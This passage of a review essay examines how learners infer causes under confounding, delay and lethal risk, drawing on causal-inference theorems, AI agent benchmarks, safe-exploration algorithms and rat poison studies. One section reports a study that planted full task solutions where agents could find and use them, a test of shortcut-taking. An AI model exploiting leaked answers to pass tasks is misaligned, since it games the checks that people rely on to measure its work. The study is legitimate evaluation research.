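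In *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding*, Ramos (2026) describes how an unmeasured cause can lead researchers to blame something harmless. Suppose nobody can record the true cause of an illness, but many harmless things go along with it. As researchers record more variables, they eventually include one of these stand-ins. As they record more people, the probability that the stand-in passes a test of statistical significance approaches 1. Other teams will probably get the same result, because the association is real. This can happen even when researchers do the statistics carefully. The proof is short and, as Ramos acknowledges, rests on familiar facts. The theorem applies to researchers who treat a significant association as a cause without defending that step.

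Recording many possible causes at once is not enough, in general, for a learner to work out the hidden factor, although some researchers had hoped it would be. D'Amour (2019) shows this with counterexamples in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. In one, the same data fit the true effects, effects nearly twice as large, and effects in the opposite direction. Adding more causes does not necessarily narrow this range.

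Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that every learner limited to observation has a minimum error of this kind. If two models fit all the observations but disagree about 40% of the possible interventions, the learner will be wrong about at least 20% of them on average in one of the two cases. A newcomer to the valley faces a similar minimum. The berry raises the risk of death by 15 percentage points if it is a poison and lowers it by 5 if it is a medicine, so a newcomer who guesses halfway between is off by 10 points in either case.

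The error does shrink when the data come from interventions. *Causal Discovery in Action* (2026) studies chain reactions in which a learner can block one part and see which others still go off. It proves that the chance of a mistake falls exponentially with the number of runs. Suppose there are ten parts, and each has at least an even chance of going off when the blocked part doesn't control it. The chance of getting any dependence wrong is then below 5% with 15 runs per blocked part, and below 1 in 30,000 with 30 runs.

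### How many experiments are enough

Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among *N* variables. They assume no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and enough trials in each experiment to show exactly which variables are related. Experimenters who can randomize only one variable at a time need *N* − 1 experiments in the worst case, but about log₂ *N* + 1 are enough if they can randomize any number at once.

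For eight variables, this means four experiments instead of seven.

| Experiment | Variables to randomize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| 4 | None |

Randomizing a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so any variable still correlated with it must be one of its effects. For every pair in the table, at least one experiment randomizes one variable and leaves the other alone. This is the same method as numbering the foods for the five tasters. The fourth experiment is necessary because the first three all randomize variable 8, which hides its usual causes. The first three would be enough for seven variables. With 1,000 variables, ten experiments can replace 999.

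When two variables may share a hidden cause, an experiment on one may not show whether the other causes it. Suppose people who eat the berry tend to cough, and an experimenter uses pepper to make some people cough but finds that they don't eat more berries. If there are no hidden causes, the berry must cause the coughing, and nobody has to eat it to find out. But if the fever season could cause both, someone has to eat the berry. In *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, Hou, Park and Li (2026) prove that when hidden causes are possible and each experiment intervenes on only one variable, experimenters must in the worst case intervene on every variable, including the most dangerous. Eight variables would then require eight interventions.

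Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph*, allow both feedback loops and hidden causes, and find that the combination can require more and larger experiments than loops alone. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) weakens faithfulness, the usual assumption about how causal links show up in data. The number of interventions its method needs grows with the square of the number of variables.

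Experiments can also reveal that a confounder exists. *Efficient Intervention Design for Causal Discovery with Latents* (2020) uses a "do-see" test, which compares people who happen to do something with people who are made to do it. If 20% of those who choose to eat the berry die, but only 11% die when everyone is made to eat it, some hidden factor must affect both eating and dying.

A learner can choose good interventions without learning the whole causal structure. The method of Khanzadeh and colleagues finds an intervention on which the remaining causal models disagree, tries it, and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when the remaining models agree about every intervention within a set cost. Finding an intervention to try can be computationally very hard, so a fast reasoner would have an advantage. The method's guarantee depends on the true model being among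 the original candidates. In tests on image classifiers, the guarantee could fail without warning when the true model was missing.

### Finding causes without experiments

Scientists have no serious doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody has run a trial that made randomly chosen people smoke for 30 years. In the 1950s, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers, a hidden factor that explains the whole difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody has found such a factor. It would also have to be more common among heavier smokers, because their risk is higher.

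In the valley, Cornfield's test doesn't rule out the fever season as the cause of the deaths. Berry eaters died four times as often as others, but they were also six times as likely to have been there during the fever season, which is more than enough to explain the difference. A dose-response pattern could be misleading too, because travelers who stayed through the worst weeks of fever might also have eaten the most berries.

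If the records include the season, the newcomer can correct for it. The method is to find the death rate within each season and then average the rates, weighting each season by its share of all travelers:

P(death | do(berry)) = Σ P(season) × P(death | berry, season)

For travelers who don't eat the berry, the same calculation gives half of 20% plus half of 2%, or 11%, which is correct. For eaters, the rate outside the fever season is missing, because nobody ate the berry then. The records show that the berry makes no difference during the fever season, but the newcomer has to assume that this is true for the rest of the year.

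Sometimes a learner can correct for a factor that nobody recorded. In an example from Sood and Shah, patients who take more insulin have higher blood sugar, because the type of diabetes affects both. If the data fall into two clusters, a learner may be able to separate the types and find that insulin lowers blood sugar within each type. This correction depends on assumptions about the clusters that may be impossible to confirm from the data.

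Knowledge of mechanisms can help even more. Emadi proves that a learner can work out the effect of every intervention from observation alone if it knows which variables affect which, the background influences are independent, and every combination of values sometimes occurs. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, give procedures for calculating effects from the available data and a diagram of the causal links, whenever the diagram allows it. A fast reasoner could apply these procedures to every old dataset it could get, but it would need another source for the diagram, such as knowledge of how fevers spread.

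If a frost killed the berry bushes one year and just as many travelers died in the fever season, this *natural experiment* would suggest that the berry probably didn't cause the deaths. An *instrument* is a factor that affects the outcome only by changing what people do. Suppose 80% of travelers at a camp near the bushes eat the berry, compared with 30% at a distant camp. If the berry adds 15 percentage points to the risk of death, the near camp's death rate should be 7.5 points higher. If the rates are equal, the berry is probably harmless. This reasoning fails if the bushes grow beside a swamp that breeds mosquitoes. *Dual Instrumental Method for Confounded Kernelized Bandits* (2022) applies instruments to learners that choose actions repeatedly.

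A *negative control* is a comparison where a real effect is implausible but the same confounder should be present. If travelers who sketched a flower that blooms only in the fever season also died more often, the season would be a more likely cause than the sketching. *Are there non-linear relationships between alcohol consumption and long-term health?*, a review of observational studies, describes the usual reasoning that a real effect is likely if the association of interest is stronger than the one for the control. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to list the suspected confounders first and then choose a control that shares them. *Negative controls* warns that the result can still mislead, because two opposite biases may cancel out and hide the confounding, or some other bias, such as faulty measurement, may create a false alarm.

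Without any such help, a learner can still put limits on the answer. Of the 1,000 travelers, 80 ate the berry and died, and nobody knows what it would have done to the 600 who didn't eat it. If everyone had eaten it, the death rate would have been between 8% and 68%. This range is too wide to show whether the berry is safe, but any prediction outside it must be wrong, whatever the hidden confounders are. Taufiq uses similar bounds to test "digital twins", which are computer simulations of real systems such as patients.

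### When the experiment can kill

A learner that chooses its actions at random doesn't need any of these methods. If travelers flip a coin to decide whether to eat the berry, the season can't influence the coin, and any lasting difference in deaths between those who eat it and those who don't must come from the berry.

A learner that follows its own inclinations lacks this protection. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) describes an earlier model by Bareinboim and others, originally illustrated with drunk and sober gamblers in a casino. In the paper's own example, rich patients always take a treatment and are healthier anyway, while poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. The average result for people who take the treatment therefore mixes its effect with the effect of wealth, so the learner has to consider each group separately.

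An inclination can be useful evidence. Suppose that half of all people have a trait that makes them crave red berries and also makes red berries bad for them, while the other half have the same problem with blue ones. The berry they crave makes them ill 30% of the time, and the other one 10% of the time. If people eat what they crave, the observed illness rate is 30% for both colors. In a trial that assigns berries by coin flip, the rate is 20% for both, so the choice appears not to matter. A learner that notes its craving before each choice, and keeps separate records for each craving, will learn to eat the berry it doesn't crave.

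Choosing at random is risky because the learner must take the suspect action about half the time. To have an 80% chance of telling the poison valley from the harmless one, about 75 travelers would have to eat the berry and 75 go without. If the berry is poisonous, about 11 more eaters than non-eaters would die. A lone newcomer couldn't complete such a trial, because their own death would end it.

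Confounding therefore limits a learner most where trials are lethal. If the berry caused only a stomach ache, the newcomer could flip a coin each morning to decide whether to eat it, and have a good answer within a year. Because it may kill, the newcomer has to rely on what happened to other people, who ate it for reasons of their own. Deaths can also distort the records, as when a newcomer asks only the oldest people in a village about a stream. Hou and colleagues designed their method partly for gene experiments with the same problem, in which researchers can measure only the cells that survive.

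If many people in a group already eat the berry, the group has one safer option, which is to persuade a randomly chosen half of them to stop. This exposes nobody to a new danger, and if deaths fall in that half, the berry was killing people. Investigators with several rival explanations for a real disease can sometimes test one of them this way. But the test requires people who still eat the berry and will agree to stop, so a newcomer alone with old records can't run it.

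## Experiments with artificial agents

The theorems mostly describe worst-case environments. Experiments in simulated worlds can show how a learner does in more ordinary ones. During 2026, AI systems in one such experiment went from failing almost completely to learning faster than people.

### Unexplained games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games without instructions, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has a few controls, which may include five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as flowers, so prior knowledge helps little beyond basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and other agents.

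The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. If a typical person who completed a level took 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI gets the square of 10/20, or 25%, for that level. A run ends if the AI uses five times as many actions as the typical person. Later levels count for more, and the total score is the average across all games. The score counts only actions that affect the game, not computation. It therefore measures how much of the observation budget the AI uses, and is a fairly direct test of how far thinking can replace trials.

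In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The next version, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recordings of these two models and reports that they usually identified what an action did but failed to work out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its sixth action that one control turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container the right way before dipping it. In another game, it completed the first level in 37 actions with the wrong theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. A newcomer who has lived for a month with a wrong theory of which plants are safe is in a similar position.

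Later in the year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize analyzed efficiency in a run that scored 98.6%. In that run, the model took fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even once it could finish the games.

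Both of those scores come from a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. Astra's best score there was 62.7%, compared with 98.6% at the same reasoning effort when its reasoning was preserved. The games and the information they gave were the same in both setups, so the gap seems to come from how much of its earlier reasoning the model could keep.

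Astra's notes partly show how it replaced trials with thinking. It used a compact shorthand to record positions, rules and plans, such as the order in which to lengthen and shorten two moving parts. In a third setup, where it could run programs, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat, modeled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. Planning with a model like this uses no actions in the game.

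The earlier models could have made the same observations, so they mainly lacked the ability to use them. This is good evidence that a better reasoner can sometimes need far fewer trials. But some of the improvement may come from prior knowledge. ARC Prize suspects that AI models had trained on many puzzles like those in its two previous benchmarks. It tried to prevent this with the new games by keeping most of them private and making the private games unlike the public ones.

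### What the games leave out

Players lose little by failing in these games. The people who set the human baseline could restart a level whenever they liked, some games let the player undo a move, and at least one gives the player three lives. The designers argue that counting actions also covers risk, because a player who takes fewer actions meets fewer hazards. But a fatal move counts the same as any other wasted move, so a reckless player would outscore a careful one if recklessness saved ten actions and dying added only five.

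ARC Prize describes the games' mechanics as deterministic and closed-ended, and doesn't consider them representative of the real world. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one trial is enough to learn whether the action is dangerous there. No action has a small random chance of killing the player. The game doesn't advance until the player acts, and it shows the effect of each action immediately, although the player may not learn until the end of a level whether a plan was right. Confounding is also a minor problem, because the player chooses every action and can repeat it to see whether the effect recurs.

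The way the games were selected makes these difficulties even less likely. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that ten people tried each game for at most 30 minutes, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed it, so a game whose main danger took a year to appear could not have been included. Astra's score is therefore good evidence about learning unfamiliar rules, but it provides little evidence about any of the four difficulties.

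### Unexpected clues

A dead bird beside a stream could warn a newcomer not to drink, but only if the newcomer thinks about what it means. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents use clues they weren't looking for. In three sets of computer tasks, they put the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it, for example in a file called "solution.sh".

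In one set of tasks, agents typed commands into a computer terminal. They came across the solution in about 80% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. Another set covered everyday tasks such as managing notes and calendars. In 97.5% of runs, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a help page offering a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but it used the command in 0.5%.

The researchers used another model to check whether agents that saw the solution but didn't use it had suspected a trap. It found no case of suspicion in their reasoning, which usually didn't mention the solution at all. When the researchers put the solution in the instructions instead, the agents solved many more tasks.

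When the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of terminal runs in which it used the solution rose from 11% to 37%. The extra reasoning let the agent make more use of an observation it had already made. Giving agents a special tool for editing files made them use the solution less often, perhaps because they started editing without looking around first.

The three models in this study were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates probably don't apply to newer models. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have done so well in games whose rules weren't explained if it ignored most surprises. Running the same test on newer models might not show whether they ignore surprises, because a well-behaved model could notice a leaked answer and choose not to use it.

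In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore simulated worlds, such as a house full of objects, for up to 100 steps without a task. They counted how many of the places, objects and possible actions on a prepared list each agent discovered. Agents trained only to complete tasks tended to stop early or keep returning to the same few things. When the researchers also rewarded discoveries during training, agents explored more widely and did better on later tasks.

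However, this reward includes no penalty for danger. An agent that learned from it in a forest would have a reason to taste every plant. Theorists have proved that certain agents with similar curiosity will eventually destroy or incapacitate themselves.

### Agents that die and come back

Mistakes have heavier consequences in survival games. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 AI models into a shared online world for seven hours. Each model controlled a character that had to eat, rest, make tools, build a shelter and fight through dungeons. The models could read the game's guide but couldn't search the web or ask a person for help.

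Eleven of the 14 models kept their characters' food and energy from running out at least 85% of the time. Every model whose character starved found food and recovered, and GPT-6 Astra's character never starved. The models had more trouble in the dungeons, where only four got past the first floor. Twelve models filled at most two of their five equipment slots, so their characters fought without full armor.

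Astra came sixth with 38.9 points out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 48.7. These scores measure how much of the game's content a character completed, so a cautious model could get a low score without being in much danger. Each model played only once, so a second run might have ranked them differently.

The models usually recovered from mistakes that produced an error message, although one of them tried to build on invalid sites 468 times. They did worse without such a prompt, and a slow poison wouldn't provide one either. Five models finished all 37 pieces of a shelter, but two of them, Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, didn't add a lock. The guide explained the lock on the same page as the shelter, and it required only two units of wood and one of stone. Even recent models can fail to use something they have read, though they may have forgotten it rather than ignored it.

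A character that dies in ASIWorld can return to the dungeon, where its enemy may still have injuries from the previous fight. A model can therefore wear down an opponent by losing to it several times.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *OpenKAGE*) counted agents' deaths over 30 game days on the hard setting of Minecraft, a game where players dig, build and fight monsters. The agents worked in groups of three, but each lived alone in its own copy of the same world. An agent that died came back to life with all its possessions.

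At dawn, each agent reviewed the previous day and wrote a private diary entry with dates and places, along with general advice that any agent could use. In an example from the agents' instructions, the diary records that a zombie killed the agent on day 2 when it had no torches, and the advice is to stock up on torches before entering an unlit area. Every two days, a language model merged the group's advice, combining duplicates and checking whether contradictory claims might hold under different conditions. The agents also shared short programs for common jobs.

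Yuan and colleagues counted a death as a repeat if the same agent had already died from the same cause at most 16 blocks away. The table gives averages for 30 agents per version, all using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

| Version | Deaths per agent | Repeat deaths per agent |
|---|---|---|
| No memory from one day to the next | 27.9 | 15.1 |
| Own records, no sharing | 17.4 | 8.1 |
| Sharing, with advice left unmerged | 17.6 | 10.8 |
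| Sharing, with merged advice | 16.2 | 7.4 |

Most of the improvement came from agents keeping their own records. Sharing merged advice reduced repeat deaths only from 8.1 to 7.4. That difference could easily be luck, since average deaths per agent in that version ranged from 9.7 to 26 across its ten runs. Agents that shared unmerged advice had more repeat deaths than agents that shared nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest these agents had to read many accounts of similar accidents that contained few usable rules.

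The results also varied between AI models. The full system reduced repeat deaths from 28.8 to 8.3 with one other model and from 48.7 to 27.0 with another, but only from 17.4 to 16.9 with a third. More of the third model's agents obtained obsidian, which involves working beside water and lava, and drownings increased.

Repeat deaths are an odd measure of safety for a mortal newcomer. Each agent in the full system still died about nine times in ways that were not repeats, and the first of these deaths would have been final for a mortal agent. Sharing could help a mortal agent mainly by warning it about something that had already killed another agent. The count of repeat deaths doesn't measure this benefit, because a death counts as a repeat only if the same agent had died that way before.

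In another experiment, the researchers gave one group's accumulated advice and programs to new groups that used a weaker model. Agents in these groups died an average of 19.7 times each over 30 days, compared with 25.7 times for agents that started with nothing. The inherited knowledge therefore seems to have prevented about a quarter of the deaths, but there were only three runs of each kind, all in copies of one world.

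Some games make death permanent. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player whose character dies has to start again with a new character in a new dungeon. This tests caution better than a game where characters revive. But the player can carry what it learned into the next game, and a language model may have read the detailed guides people have written to NetHack's dangers. A good score therefore would not show that the model could have discovered those dangers in a single life.

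### Expanding a safe area

A fall off a cliff can destroy a robot, so some researchers design algorithms that try to avoid serious mistakes even during training. In an early example, *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for about four hours and block its catastrophic moves. They then trained a program to imitate the person's decisions. This prevented every catastrophe when the dangers were simple, but only some when they were more complicated. The researchers concluded that their method would need far too much human labor in harder environments.

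Other algorithms start in a small area known to be safe and gradually expand it. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that must avoid steep ground. The rover has a map divided into cells and can predict exactly where each move will take it. The map doesn't show how steep the cells are, but the rover takes a slightly inaccurate slope reading wherever it goes. It is also given the maximum amount the slope can change over a given distance.

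Suppose the rover is safe on slopes of up to 55 centimeters per meter, and the slope changes by at most 8 centimeters per meter from one cell to the next. If the slope of its present cell is known with confidence to be at most 40, the next cell's slope can be at most 48, so the rover can enter it. The cell after that could have a slope of 56, so the rover has to take a reading in the nearer cell first. If the slope of its present cell could be as high as 50, the next cell's could be 58, and the rover has to stay out of it.

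In general, the algorithm accepts a new cell *s* if some cell *s*′ in the safe area satisfies

*l*(*s*′) − *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′) ≥ *h*

Here *h* is the lowest acceptable level of safety, *l*(*s*′) is the lowest level that *s*′ is likely to have, given the readings so far, and *L* is the most that safety can change per unit of distance. The algorithm also requires a safe way into the new cell and a safe way back, which keeps the rover out of traps. It then sends the rover to the cell at the edge of the safe area where the slope is least certain. The rover takes more readings there, and the process repeats. If the assumptions hold, the rover has at least a 95% chance (or another level the designers choose) of never entering an unsafe cell.

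Murali and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation with real terrain data from Mars, where one sixth of the cells were too steep. The algorithm never entered an unsafe cell, while an older method did so once. It also used less than a second of computing time to explore, compared with 11 seconds for the older method. However, it expands the safe area more cautiously and needs more steps. This tradeoff suits a rover with a slow computer, but a fast reasoner would prefer a method that uses more computation and fewer observations.

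A robot may also be unable to predict the effects of its actions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an algorithm that generates many possible models of how the robot moves and accepts a plan only if it is safe enough under every model. The algorithm corrects the models as the robot collects data, so it can accept less cautious plans later. If the most rewarding plan would provide too little new information, the algorithm looks for a safe plan that provides more. It stops exploring when no such plan is left.

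The guarantee requires at least one model to be close to the truth. If each model has a 1% chance of being close, the algorithm needs 299 models for a 95% chance that at least one is, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. In theory, the number needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot's state. If a model has a 10% chance of being close for each quantity, six quantities require about three million models. Generating them takes only computation, so a fast reasoner would have an advantage. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models were enough in practice.

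A version based on neural networks was also tested on a remote-controlled car that had to drive around a pile of tires. Starting from recordings of earlier drives, it improved its driving and kept the penalty for collisions within the limit throughout. A version that relied on an average prediction had higher collision penalties during training.

This limit applies to the average penalty per attempt, so a plan with a 1% chance of losing 100 points counts the same as one that always loses 1 point. Averaging may be reasonable for a toy car, but not for a learner that can die, because small risks of death compound over many attempts. The method also needs someone to return the car to its starting point after each attempt.

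Both algorithms need something safe to start from and a limit on how irregular the unknown part of the world can be. Vignola and colleagues point out that without such prior knowledge, no plan could be certified as safe. The algorithms also have trouble reaching safe options that lie beyond dangerous ones. The rover will never reach a flat valley if every route to it crosses a steep ridge.

A cliff violates the assumption that safety changes gradually. If the rover estimates with confidence that its present cell rises no more than 5 centimeters per meter, its rule classifies the ground as safe for six cells in every direction. It could approve a cell over the edge of a cliff. The designers could raise the limit on how quickly the slope can change, but if flat ground can be next to a vertical drop, no reading from one cell can show that the next is safe, and the rover would never leave its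 starting area. More computing wouldn't identify the right limit either, because a cliff could lie between any two measured places. The rover would need a camera or some other way to detect the edge from a distance.

A forager has the same problem with water hemlock and its edible lookalikes, unless they can measure something that changes before the danger becomes serious. The rover also needs its readings promptly. If each took a month to arrive, it might have to wait a month at the edge of the safe area before moving one cell further.

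## Experiments with animals and people

Animals often get late feedback about what they eat, because food poisoning can start hours after the meal. Rats learn so well from this late feedback that pest controllers had to look for poisons that rats wouldn't learn to avoid.

### Why rats blame the taste

Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats flavored water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They then made some rats ill with X-rays or a drug and gave others an electric shock. They later tested the flavor separately from the light and noise. Rats that had been ill avoided the flavored water but still drank plain water that came with the light and noise. Rats that had been shocked did the opposite.

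Every rat had experienced the flavor, the light and the noise together, so all three predicted the illness or the shock equally well. A learner that went only by which things occur together would have avoided all three. The rats seem to have expected from the start that illness comes from something they tasted and sudden pain from something they saw or heard.

Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. Some reviewers objected that it had too many treatments, and others that it had too few. His team then repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid a size, and illness made them avoid a taste. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* notes that the 1966 experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. For example, the experiment did not rule out that illness makes rats wary of any strong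 taste, regardless of when they had tasted it.

In a companion study the same year, Garcia, Ervin and Koelling let rats drink water sweetened with saccharin, then injected them after varying delays with a drug that made them ill. The rats learned to avoid saccharin even when the injection came 75 minutes after the drink, according to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning*. Psychologists had believed that animals learn little or nothing when the delay is longer than a few seconds, because they had found this in experiments that paired lights and sounds with food or shock. In *Learned taste aversions in rats*, Green and Rachlin made rats sick by spinning them on a turntable, and the rats developed aversions even with delays of up to nine hours between the saccharin and the spinning.

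Expecting illness to come from food makes credit assignment much easier. Suppose that in the six hours before it falls ill, a rat encounters 500 sights, sounds and smells and tastes ten foods, one of them new. A learner with no expectations must consider 510 possible causes, and it can't identify the right one from a single illness. If it considers only tastes, ten remain. If it also rules out foods it has eaten before without harm, only the new food remains, so it can learn what to avoid from one illness.

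Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, tested the last step on mice. The mice drank grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of them, while others had already had it on four earlier days. Thirty minutes later, an injection made them ill. Two days after that, the mice for which the flavor had been new avoided it, while the others still preferred it to water.

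The researchers also recorded neurons in the central amygdala, a brain region involved in this kind of learning. The new flavor activated 34% of them, compared with 17% for a familiar flavor. These neurons became much less active after the drink, but the later illness reactivated them. The brain therefore seems to recall the recent new flavor when illness arrives, instead of maintaining a signal throughout the delay. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026) found in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning* that the chemical messenger acetylcholine helps to link the flavor with the later illness.

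In all these experiments, the animals blamed harmless drinks for illness caused by the X-rays, injections or turntable. Their built-in expectation is prior knowledge about where illness usually comes from, so it fails when the source is unusual. People make the same mistake. In 1978, the psychologist Ilene Bernstein gave children an unusual ice cream shortly before chemotherapy that upsets the stomach. Only 21% of them chose it again later, compared with about 70% of children in the comparison groups. A fast reasoner would blame the drug if it knew about it, but otherwise it would mainly suspect the ice cream, like the children.

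### Fast poisons and slow ones

Wild rats usually eat very little of an unfamiliar food at first. If it makes them ill and they recover, they often refuse it from then on, which pest controllers call *bait shyness*.

*Some laboratory observations on the toxicity and acceptability of norbormide* (Greaves, 1966) describes tests of a poison that causes visible symptoms within 15 minutes and can kill within 40. Greaves gave 44 wild rats a choice between a plain biscuit meal and a tastier mixture that contained the poison, and 27 died. He later offered 11 of the survivors both foods without poison. Seven of them took at least 89% of their food from the biscuit meal, whereas no rat in an unpoisoned comparison group took more than 31% from it. The survivors therefore learned a great deal from one bad experience, but most of the rats died before they could learn from it.

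Some survivors apparently blamed the food instead of the taste of the poison. In an earlier test, Greaves had offered rats plain oatmeal and poisoned oatmeal, and some stopped eating both. Six of these rats went on to avoid oatmeal almost completely, even when none of it was poisoned. In a barn with only safe oatmeal to eat, they might have starved. Wild rabbits learned less well. Rowley (1963), in *Field enclosure experiments on the technique of poisoning the rabbit*, found that only a small proportion became shy after a poisoning, and for no more than three weeks.

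Bait shyness is one reason slow poisons generally work better, according to *Calciferols and bait shyness in the laboratory rat*. The most successful have been anticoagulants such as warfarin, which stop the liver from recycling the vitamin K it needs to make clotting factors. Blood continues to clot until the existing factors run out, generally 24 to 64 hours after a toxic dose, according to the MSD Veterinary Manual. In *Rodenticide ecotoxicology*, Cox and Smith (1992) gave ten caged wild rats poisoned pellets for a day. After 48 hours, the rats were still feeding and moving around normally, although six were bleeding from the nose and paws. They died between five and eleven days after the poisoned meal.

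Hadler and Buckle (1992), in *Forty Five Years of Anticoagulant Rodenticides*, argue that the symptoms come too late for a rat to connect them with the bait. This fits the taste experiments, in which rats connected a flavor with later illness across gaps of hours at most. Familiarity with the bait probably makes the aversion even harder to learn. A rat that drinks a new flavor once without harm resists learning an aversion to it for at least three weeks, and a poisoned rat may eat the bait for two days without trouble before it starts to bleed.

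Anticoagulants may cause some bait shyness, although Hadler and Buckle, who both worked for companies in the pest control business, say they cause none. Some evidence comes from an older study, *The Action of Dicoumarol on Laboratory and Wild Rats*, in which Armour and Barnett tested an early anticoagulant on an isolated refuse tip. Seven weeks of baiting killed about three quarters of the rats, but another 14 weeks with a different bait barely reduced their numbers. At two other sites, the rats ate less and less of the bait. Changing the food mixed with the poison stopped this decline for a while.

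Armour and Barnett then gave 16 wild rats a choice of plain or sugared flour, and most preferred the sugared kind. They put the poison in the sugared flour for three or four days, then offered both kinds without it. Six rats switched to plain flour, four of them only after several days, and seven others liked the sugared flour less than before. No comparison group ate the same foods without poison, so some rats may just have tired of sugar. Rats also disliked the taste of this poison in other tests. Still, the results suggest that some rats can slowly learn to avoid a poison that takes days to act.

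Once it began to bleed, a fast reasoner in the rat's place would consider everything it had eaten that week, not just in the past few hours, and would suspect any new food. Whether this saved its life would depend on the poison. Warfarin typically takes about five daily doses to kill a rat, so a rat that suspected the bait at the first sign of bleeding might stop in time. With brodifacoum, a later and much stronger anticoagulant, 1.3 grams of bait is enough to kill half of all rats, and a rat eats 20 to 30 grams of food a day. The reasoner would already have eaten a lethal dose by the time it had symptoms.

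Reluctance to eat new food offers some protection even here, because it doesn't depend on identifying the poison. When researchers put out brodifacoum bait on British farms for one day, it killed only 41% of the rats. Seven days of baiting still killed only 68%, because some rats hadn't eaten enough of it. But rats don't seem to warn each other. In experiments, the psychologist Bennett Galef and colleagues found that rats come to prefer a food they have smelled on another rat's breath, even if that rat is ill.

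### Judging causes after a delay

People can reason about delays, but in some experiments they misjudge causes when the effect comes only a few seconds later. In 1989, Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson asked people to judge how strongly pressing a computer's space bar made a triangle flash on the screen. Each press had a 75% chance of causing a flash, and the triangle never flashed otherwise. The researchers varied the delay between press and flash from 0 to 16 seconds, and people's ratings fell as the delay grew. With delays of more than two seconds, people rated the space bar no higher than one that had no effect on the triangle.

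One explanation is that people, like rats with lights and shocks, can't learn across a longer gap. Another is that they expect computers to respond immediately. In *Rethinking temporal contiguity and the judgement of causality* (Buehner and May, 2003), people who knew there might be a delay were much less affected by it. In 2004, Buehner and May told some people that the switch controlled an energy-saving bulb, a type known to light up slowly, and these people rated the switch as highly with a delay as without one. In some later experiments, people even judged a cause to be stronger when its effect came late, because they had reason to expect a delay.

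Young children also use such knowledge. In a 1976 experiment by Mendelson and Shultz, children aged about four to seven watched someone drop marbles into two holes in a box. A bell always rang five seconds after a marble went into the first hole. A marble sometimes went into the second hole just before the ring, but the bell did not ring when a marble went into that hole alone. When a tube seemed to connect the box to the bell, so that a marble would need time to roll down it, most children chose the first hole. Without the tube, they mostly chose the second, which was less reliably followed by the ring but closer to it in time.

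In *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time*, Gong, Pacer and colleagues (2025) modeled an ideal learner with perfect perception and unlimited memory and computing power. Other things being equal, even this learner favors causes that act quickly and after a predictable delay, because more rival causes can occur during a longer gap. The model accounts for people's judgments in seven earlier sets of experimental data, so people's preference for short, predictable delays seems reasonable.

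But a fast reasoner need not share the failure after two seconds. Suppose someone presses the space bar at irregular moments, about once a second, and each press causes a flash exactly eight seconds later. About eight presses fall between each press and its flash, which is confusing for a person. A fast reasoner could test every possible delay against the record and find that only eight seconds fits all the flashes. It could also press once and wait, as the people in the experiment were free to do. If the delay varied unpredictably between one and 16 seconds, no single delay would fit all the flashes, and the reasoner would need to see many more flashes or press much less often.

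### Rare outcomes learned from experience

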